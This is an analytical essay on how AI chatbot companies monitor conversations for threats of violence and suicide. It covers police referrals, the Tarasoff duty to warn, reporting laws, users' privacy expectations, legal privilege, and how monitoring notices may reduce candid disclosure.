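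Tumbler Ridge, often the first example in arguments for lower thresholds, supports lowering only the threshold for referral. The automated system flagged the account and reviewers read it, so a more sensitive classifier would have changed nothing at that point. The failure, if it was one, was in the decision about referral. O'Leary nevertheless promised to reassess the automated systems' thresholds from time to time. Lower thresholds might have helped with the second account, but they would also give more material to a team that reportedly has too much to read already.

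The available evidence supports a second review of flagged accounts more strongly than it supports many more police visits. OpenAI could re-examine accounts it had banned for violence, check whether the same users had opened new ones, and have a different reviewer read the borderline cases. These steps take staff, but they don't require certainty about a user's intentions, and the harm from a mistake is mostly a loss of privacy.

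### What the law asks of clinicians

Psychotherapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

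Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The university had argued that therapists can't predict violence reliably. The court accepted that prediction was difficult, but said therapists need only show the skill ordinarily expected of their profession and would not be negligent for mistakes they made while doing so.

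Somebody called the police in this case and it made no difference, though people often cite the case as a reason to call them. The missing step was a warning to the woman herself. A chatbot company often can't give that warning, because it may not know who a user means by "she" or where she lives.

California later narrowed the rule by statute, so that a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction, towards referring users who have not said whom they might attack. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and may be able to arrange treatment the same day, so the law can leave vaguer dangers to clinical judgement. A company has only the text, and the user may never answer another question, so it has a reason to refer users even when they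 name no target. But it also knows less about whether the text is true, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before referring someone.

One of the judges in *Tarasoff*, William Clark, warned that the duty would increase violence, because patients would avoid treatment or stop being frank in it. The economist Griffin Edwards tested a version of this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing American states that adopted different rules at different times. Mandatory duties to warn were associated with a 5% rise in homicides. That is surprisingly large given how few killers are in therapy, and states that changed their laws may have differed in other ways. The result still gives reason to doubt that a duty to report only saves lives.

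### A reporting duty for companies

In O'Leary's letter, OpenAI told the Canadian government it would voluntarily set up direct contacts with the police, keep working on its criteria and improve its detection of banned users who return. A law could go further, but it would have to specify when companies must report.

A duty to report could begin when a company knows about a threat, as it does under the American rule on child exploitation material. Companies must report the material they find but don't have to look for it. For images, this has produced large numbers of reports. For threats, it could backfire, because a company that becomes liable once an employee has read a conversation has a reason to let fewer employees read conversations. A company could also protect itself by reporting everything, which would leave the police to sort through the reports.

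Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. Legislators had in mind services that store users' posts, and it is less clear how far the article covers private conversations with a chatbot. Suicide would mostly fall outside it, since attempting suicide is generally not a crime in Europe.

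A more modest California law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state receives only a count, without names, so the reporting puts no individual user at risk. A similar rule for violence could require companies to report the number of flags, reviews, bans and police referrals, which OpenAI's announcement omitted.

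Courts may act before legislators do. Families of victims in Tumbler Ridge have filed lawsuits, according to Particle.news, and the therapists' duty also began with a lawsuit by bereaved parents. To find OpenAI negligent, a court would have to decide what a reasonable company would have done with the account in June 2025. Chatbot reviewers are not an established profession with ordinary standards that the court could apply.

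### Errors that nobody hears about

The Tumbler Ridge case became known because the attack happened and someone then connected the attacker to an account. If reviewers in June 2025 decided not to refer 500 other users, and none of them hurt anyone, journalists would have no reason to write about those decisions. Notorious cases will therefore be mostly misses, however good the reviewers are. The cases a company chooses to publicise are biased the other way, towards successes. A referral that led to a pointless visit will appear in neither group unless the person complains in public.

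Hindsight will also make details of the June 2025 conversations that seemed ambiguous at the time look like obvious warnings. O'Leary's assurance that the new criteria would catch the account is weak evidence for them, because a rule of referring every user who mentions a weapon might catch it as well. To judge the new criteria, OpenAI would have to apply them to all the accounts it reviewed that month and count how many other people it would have reported.

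A successful referral is even harder to recognise than a miss. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, either the visit prevented one or there was never going to be one. An arrest doesn't show which, as the Brazilian case illustrates, and even a conviction for making threats would not prove that the person was going to carry them out.

Random samples would avoid some of these problems. An independent team could draw 3,000 conversations that reviewers had dismissed and check a year later whether any of the users had appeared in court records for violence. If none had, the team could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. But if the company dismisses 100,000 users' conversations a year, up to about 100 of those users could still be dangerous.

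## What confidentiality users expect, what they get, and how monitoring affects what they say

When a reviewer reads a user's conversation and dismisses it, the user will probably never find out. If they had known a person might read it, they might have typed something vaguer, or nothing. How candid people remain with chatbots therefore depends partly on who they think can see their words, and on what happens when they learn they were wrong.

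### What users believe

Americans who use ChatGPT generally suspect that their chats aren't private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 of them how strongly they agreed with statements about privacy. On average, they agreed that they had privacy concerns about their conversations with ChatGPT and disagreed that those conversations would stay private. Although 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% said they discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% said they discussed their finances.

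People know much less about the details. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) asked 1,944 American adults whether they knew six facts about AI chats, including that a company's employees can review them. Only 25% knew that courts and police can subpoena chats, meaning demand them by legal order, and 43% knew none of the six facts.

*A New Survey Highlights Risks of Using AI for Legal Advice* (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025) reports that half of the 1,000 chatbot users surveyed by Kolmogorov Law, a Californian law firm, in October 2025 didn't know courts could obtain their chats. DuckDuckGo's result was bleaker, perhaps partly because its sample included people who don't use chatbots. Both sponsors stand to gain from alarm, since DuckDuckGo runs a private chatbot and Kolmogorov Law sells legal advice. But people who read a list of facts may claim to have known them already, so even 25% could be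 too high.

DuckDuckGo also reports that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from somebody they knew. The survey listed close friends, parents, colleagues, doctors and therapists, but not spouses. The 32% can include people who also confided in another person, such as a woman who told her husband and ChatGPT about a miscarriage but not her colleagues.

Interviews show where some of the false beliefs come from. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting mainly people who worried about it. Seven participants believed that the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US medical privacy law, or similar rules covered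 their chats. One of them had signed confidentiality papers with every therapist she had seen, and assumed that ChatGPT's terms of service contained the same promise.

Seventeen of the 21 people interviewed had only a vague idea of how companies store or use what they type, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. Their most common worry was that employers, insurers or other outsiders would see their chats. One man who was self-conscious about his weight felt safe because "my life is nothing special". The interviews took place in 2024, before the best-known police referrals, and the sample is too small to show how common any of these beliefs are.

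The surveys and the interviews are consistent if people are generally suspicious of technology companies but have no clear picture of what the companies do. Such a vague suspicion may not stop anyone from typing, though people might stop if they learned a specific fact, such as that a reviewer read a stranger's chat last week and called the police.

### Open with the chatbot, wary of the company

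Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI in early 2025. They distinguish privacy towards the chatbot from privacy towards the company that runs it. Most participants were very open with the chatbot. One said of her Replika that "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Participants were more careful about the company, and many felt unsure or powerless about what it did with their data. One man shared sexual matters and relationship secrets but ranked them in the "medium range", below his deepest secrets.

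The same distinction may explain why participants in *Digital Confessions* feared judgement less from a chatbot but told it nothing more intimate.

Younger and more technical users confide in chatbots too. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports on ten computer science students, one of whom had shared fears with ChatGPT that would be hard to tell a close friend.

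Some people protect their privacy in ways that make triage harder. Ten of the participants Kwesi and colleagues interviewed withheld or disguised details, which they said made them far more comfortable disclosing emotions. A woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot for a story about "a 65-year-old woman in a book" and then discussed her own problems through the character. Another participant avoided giving exact times.

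A classifier that has learned to ignore fiction could ignore the woman with the imaginary character. Timing also distinguishes an old thought from a plan for tonight. Worry about privacy can therefore make disclosures less useful without changing their number. But some of these users would presumably say nothing if they couldn't disguise themselves, so a company can't get clearer disclosures simply by discouraging disguise.

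### What companies do with the chats

Six leading American AI companies feed users' chats back into their models, and only some let users opt out, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations with Claude by default in 2025. If users don't opt out, it may keep their conversations for up to five years, according to the New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude almost exclusively for mental health because of its "better data privacy protections", though those protections depend partly on whether the user has opted out.

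Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily remove it. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that reviewed chats can remain stored for up to three years after the user deletes them. One company may keep flagged conversations for two years and the safety classifier's scores for seven. Someone's high self-harm score could therefore stay on record for up to five years after the conversation behind it is gone, and nobody could check whether the classifier had made a mistake, such as misreading a song lyric.

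Courts can also override a company's promise to delete. In May 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs, including those users had deleted. Willison (2025) notes that the obligation ended on 9 October, with some exceptions. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* describes objections to the order from Reddit users who had no part in the lawsuit. One objected because a lawyer might have to read people's temporary chats.

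Users probably least expect contractors to read their conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes with whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The summary sometimes includes what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes.

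Reporters asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication, but afterward pointed to a help page. In the European Union, a company collecting people's data must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipients can't identify them. According to Constantin, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025. Anthropic also uses human review to improve its models, but says it does so only for users who opt in.

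Project Lily is separate from safety review. Its contractors work to improve ChatGPT's replies, and a contractor who reads about a suicide plan doesn't know whose it is. Unless OpenAI can trace the conversation and act quickly, a user in danger can lose privacy without gaining any protection.

### Requests from governments

Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI hands over user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The company counts three kinds of request. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, cover names, email addresses and payment details. Content requests, such as search warrants, cover what people typed and what ChatGPT replied. Emergency requests are based on a danger to someone's life or safety.

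| Requests received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in a year and a half, but the 146 it received in the first half of 2026 are still few compared with its more than a billion users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. It reports national security requests separately, and only as a range from 0 to 249.

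OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. In the previous six months, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' chats. Unless the rate of those requests has nearly tripled since June, OpenAI now volunteers information about users more often than officials seek their chats with a warrant. Users who worry only about subpoenas are overlooking what may be the more common way their information reaches the authorities.

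Police also get chats without involving the company. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs, often after someone had let officers search their phone. In one, a student suspected of damaging parked cars agreed to a search, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. Twelve is a minimum, because police and litigants don't have to present all the evidence they collect.

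### Confidentiality and privilege

Therapy patients have two legal protections that are easy to confuse. Confidentiality is the therapist's duty not to volunteer what a patient said, with exceptions such as a serious threat to someone else. Privilege usually lets the patient keep certain confidential communications with the therapist out of evidence, even when the other side in a lawsuit demands them.

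A record can be confidential without being privileged. HIPAA requires clinics to keep health information confidential but permits them to disclose it under a court order or a qualifying subpoena, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* explains. The separate psychotherapy privilege may then keep a patient's words out of the case. Ordinary chatbot users have neither protection, only the company's promises, which it can change, and whatever general privacy law applies where they live. OpenAI, for example, promises to notify users before disclosing their data in a civil case, where legally possible and appropriate.

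The US Supreme Court recognised the psychotherapist privilege for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It reasoned that patients would say less to their therapists without the privilege, so courts would gain little evidence by refusing it. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because users already confide in them without a privilege, and many don't know they lack one, so courts do gain evidence for now. The argument will become stronger if users learn this and begin to say less.

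Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the order to preserve deleted chats was in force. That September, he wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that conversations with AI need the same level of protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. But under his proposal, automated systems would still monitor for serious misuse, and people might review the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life and plans to harm others. The privilege would therefore limit what courts could demand far more than what OpenAI could read. Someone who heard only the comparison to a doctor could easily assume that it limited both equally.

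Critics say the main flaw in a privilege for AI chats is that AI companies owe their users no duties comparable to those that professionals owe clients in relationships protected by established privileges. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that it is hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the company can mine them for training or advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. A broad privilege might also encourage people to route incriminating material through a chatbot to keep it from courts. Courts can demand even a diary, so the intimacy of a record has never been enough to make it privileged.

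Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, told Quartz that he could imagine a privilege in limited circumstances, after a "clear announcement" that the chatbot was about to act as a doctor or lawyer. This would suit somebody who sits down for a therapy session better than it would suit Sophie Rottenberg, whose conversations about suicide were in the same log as recipes and cover letters. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* also often disclosed diagnoses and traumas while ostensibly using the chatbot for something else. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested protecting vetted systems that licensed professionals supervise, but few people who confide in a general chatbot late at night would be using one.

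Courts have so far decided the narrower question of whether chats count as preparation for a lawsuit, which American law protects under the work-product doctrine. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to protect a financial executive's conversations with Claude about his defence in a fraud investigation. Claude is not a lawyer, and the executive's lawyers had not asked him to use it. The New York City Bar Association criticises the judge's reliance on Anthropic's privacy policy. Email and cloud storage companies also reserve the right to process users' files and obey court orders, and lawyers use those services without giving up confidentiality.

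Other courts have been more protective. Federal courts in Michigan and Colorado shielded AI-assisted work by people representing themselves. In June 2026, a Texas judge privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that a company had withheld and agreed with the Michigan approach, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The same month, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a case, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

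These decisions would not protect someone who had typed about wanting to die, because that person was not preparing a lawsuit. Laura Abelson, an expert in evidence law, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to find such chats privileged. When a teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health, the defence put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT into the public record. One of his lawyers said that a boy of 15 may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist, "without realizing that it could end up in a defense expert's report".

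### Experiments on promises, warnings and anonymity

Survey researchers have long tested whether people answer more freely when told their answers are confidential. Singer, von Thurn and Miller pooled these experiments in *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995) and found that stronger assurances did not improve response overall, but did improve it slightly when the questions were sensitive. Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992) found that elaborate assurances could make people less willing to take part, presumably because a long promise makes them think there is something to worry about.

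Doctors face a harder version of the problem, because they can't honestly promise to keep everything secret. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, played 562 pupils at three Californian high schools one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment, chosen at random. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

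Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to tell the doctor about sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. After the unconditional promise, 72% would return for another visit, compared with 62% after an honest promise that stated the exceptions. That is a considerable drop, but 62% is still higher than the 53% who would return to a doctor who said nothing about confidentiality.

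The last comparison, in which a promise of confidentiality with stated limits did better than silence, may not carry over to chatbots. Pupils who hear nothing from a doctor may imagine a call to their parents, so a promise with exceptions would reassure them. The same promise would alarm the many chatbot users who, when told nothing, imagine that no human is involved. The pupils were also only imagining an appointment, and most had no emergency to hide.

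A 2011 study of soldiers suggests a much larger effect. Warner and colleagues compared the official health screening of 3,502 American soldiers back from Iraq with an anonymous survey that 1,712 of them also completed. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and interest in treatment two to four times as often on the anonymous survey. Of those whose anonymous answers indicated depression or post-traumatic stress, about 20% said they had been uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form.

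These two results are hard to reconcile, because if only that 20% had hidden their symptoms, anonymity would have raised the rate by about a quarter, not doubled it. Some soldiers may have hidden symptoms without admitting any discomfort. Soldiers with symptoms may also have been more eager to volunteer for the anonymous survey, in which case the true effect of anonymity is smaller than it looks. Soldiers also had more to fear from the official form than most users have from a chatbot review, because their careers were at stake.

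Researchers have only just begun to test privacy notices inside chatbots. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues built a copy of ChatGPT with a panel that appeared when a student tried to send names, addresses, dates of birth or similar identifiers. The panel warned the student, offered to replace the details with fake or vaguer ones, and linked to the settings for memory and training. Ten students did office tasks, such as drafting emails and searching contracts, using information the researchers supplied. They all used the version without the panel first, so practice could partly explain any change in the second session.

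This design can show whether people learn to protect a telephone number, but not whether someone who reads "a reviewer may see this" stops describing a suicide plan, because the panel looked for identifiers rather than feelings and the secrets were invented. The closest evidence is still the Ellie experiment, in which people who believed a stranger was watching were more guarded, and the study by Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, in which a chatbot's promise to forget made people more comfortable at first but not measurably more honest.

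### The cost of telling people

Suppose 100 users are in danger, 80 of them disclose it, and a classifier detects 90% of the disclosures. It finds 72 people. If a plain notice about monitoring cuts the number who disclose to 50, the same classifier finds 45. These numbers are invented. The table shows the results if disclosure falls by the proportions the experiments suggest.

| Effect of the notice | People who disclose | People found |
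|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 72 |
| Falls as it did without a promise in Ford and colleagues' study | 67 | 60 |
| Invented example | 50 | 45 |
| Halves, the smaller gap among Warner's soldiers | 40 | 36 |
| Falls by three quarters, the larger gap | 20 | 18 |

The range from 18 to 60 is too wide to guide a decision, and neither study tested a notice in a chatbot. But the range shows that the notice could matter more than any likely improvement in the classifier, because even a perfect classifier would find only 50 of the 100 people if only 50 disclosed.

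The number of people helped also depends on how many of those found accept help. If half of the 72 refuse because they feel spied on, the company helps 36. It also helps 36 if 80% of the 45 who knew about monitoring accept. Nobody has measured whether an honest warning makes people more willing to accept help, so this example shows only that the two approaches shouldn't be judged by 72 and 45 alone.

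Secrecy may not last either. Suppose users learn of the monitoring through a scandal and disclosure falls to 30, lower than if the company had been open from the start, because they feel deceived. The classifier then finds 27. Over ten years, a company that kept quiet would find more people than an open one only if the secret lasted more than four years. Journalists described Project Lily in September 2026, and OpenAI publicises its referrals, so few companies should count on four years.

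### Candour that rests on a false belief

The calculation so far counts every person found as a gain. In the invented example, 30 of the 80 people who disclosed would have kept quiet if they had known about the monitoring. The classifier found 27 of those 30, and they account for the whole advantage of not telling users, which is that it finds 72 people instead of 45.

Those people agreed to tell a chatbot something, but that isn't consent to a reviewer reading it if they didn't know that one could. Pointing to the company's policies is a weak defence when 13 of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed had never read one. It is weaker still if every reply from the chatbot encourages intimacy while the warning is on a help page.

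A better defence is that saving a life can justify acting without consent. Doctors treat unconscious patients, and therapists warn people whom a patient has threatened. But a therapist normally explains the exceptions before the patient begins to talk, so the patient can choose whether to describe a plan. Overriding someone's wishes in an emergency is easier to justify than keeping every user uninformed in case one of them has an emergency.

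Users include many people who are in no danger. If 3,000 of them disclose suicidal thoughts, as in the earlier example, and a notice would have reduced their number by the same proportion, then 1,125 people in no danger also spoke under a false belief, about 42 for each additional person found. Most of them would only see a helpline banner, which reveals nothing to anyone. The lack of consent matters much more if a contractor reads the conversation or the company gives it to the police. This suggests that companies owe users the clearest warning about responses that involve other people, even if those are rare.

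### Ways to reconcile candour and safety

The least disruptive change is to limit what companies do with data that their safety systems collect. A company could promise not to use flagged conversations for training, advertising or quality review, and to delete the risk scores when it deletes the text. Triage could continue as before, because none of those uses helps the person who wrote the message. Tran and colleagues give some reason to think users would care. They showed each participant 30 short scenarios about sharing ChatGPT data, and only consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details changed how acceptable the sharing seemed. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (advertising or assessing mental health) made no detectable difference, so a good purpose may not be enough to persuade users to accept it.

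Such limits would also make safety systems harder to improve. Developers need old flags to see what a classifier missed, and they need years of data to learn whether flagged people later came to harm. If a company deletes the history of a user it banned for violence, it may fail to recognise the same person on a new account. An exception for safety research would partly answer this objection, but users would have to trust the company to keep it narrow. One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study had turned off training on her ChatGPT messages and still wasn't sure OpenAI was honest about it.

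Choosing a contact in advance solves the problem of consent more completely, because the user decides while calm who should hear about a crisis and can choose a sister instead of the police. But it works badly for people who hide their distress from everyone who loves them. Rottenberg might have named her best friend, or named nobody because she didn't want her friend to know.

A teenager's contact is often a parent, whether or not the teenager wants that. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a survey of 1,295 American high school students, a quarter said they would go without health care in some situations if their parents might find out. A teenager who reacts to parental alerts in the same way would stop using the linked account for anything serious. The survey is decades old and asked about doctors, but teenagers have no obvious reason to mind less now.

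Published referral rules would let users see, before they speak, what can get them referred to the police. Someone with frightening violent thoughts and no wish to act on them could learn that talking about them doesn't normally lead to a referral. But a person with a real plan could read the same rules and leave out whatever triggers one. Vague rules would be harder to evade but wouldn't reassure anyone. OpenAI's looser criteria, which no longer require a target, means and timing, are harder to evade, but they also make it harder for everyone else to predict what the company will do.

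A company can also change its rules after people have spoken, as OpenAI did after it reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account. Most people would approve of using the newer rules in that case. But users can't rely on the rules in force when they typed unless a company applies new rules only to new conversations, and few companies would ignore an old threat because it was made before the rules changed.

A notice shown just before a sensitive conversation would reach people who never read policies. Nine participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to recognise mental health conversations and offer privacy prompts or temporary chats. One of them said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN". Google's Gemini already warns users not to enter anything "you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", which IAPP regards as unusually candid.

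Gemini's wording is a poor model for a notice to someone in crisis, because it tells them to keep quiet. A notice could instead explain that software checks for danger, that a person may read the chat if someone's life seems at risk, and what the company will and won't do next. It would still deter some disclosures, possibly from the people in most danger. This is the most serious objection to any of these options, because people could die. A notice that appears only after the software detects distress also comes too late for the user to choose freely whether to make the first disclosure.

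Companies could measure how much their notices reduce disclosure. They could randomly show consenting adults different notices for a few weeks, with helpline information in every version, and compare how many people in each group disclosed suicidal thoughts and how many accepted the help offered. The results would show whether the fall in disclosure is closer to the schoolchildren's or the soldiers', though they would not identify who was in danger.

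The most private option is a mode in which nobody at the company can read the conversation, and so nobody there can hand it over. The model runs either on the user's own device or in a sealed part of a server that hides the text from the provider. Altman says OpenAI is developing features that would keep data private even from its own employees. But any part of a conversation that leaves the protected system, for long-term memory or human safety review, may become readable again. Copies on a phone remain available to anyone who can search it.

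Unreviewed chats would suit people who stay silent for fear of being reported, but they would also suit people planning violence who share that fear, some of whom reviewers would have caught. Careful planners can already avoid review by running an open model at home, which reduces the loss, but many people who plan attacks are not careful. Suicidal users would lose less. Software on the device could still show them a helpline number, encourage them to call a friend, and offer to message a contact with their consent, though it could not send anyone to help if they stopped replying.
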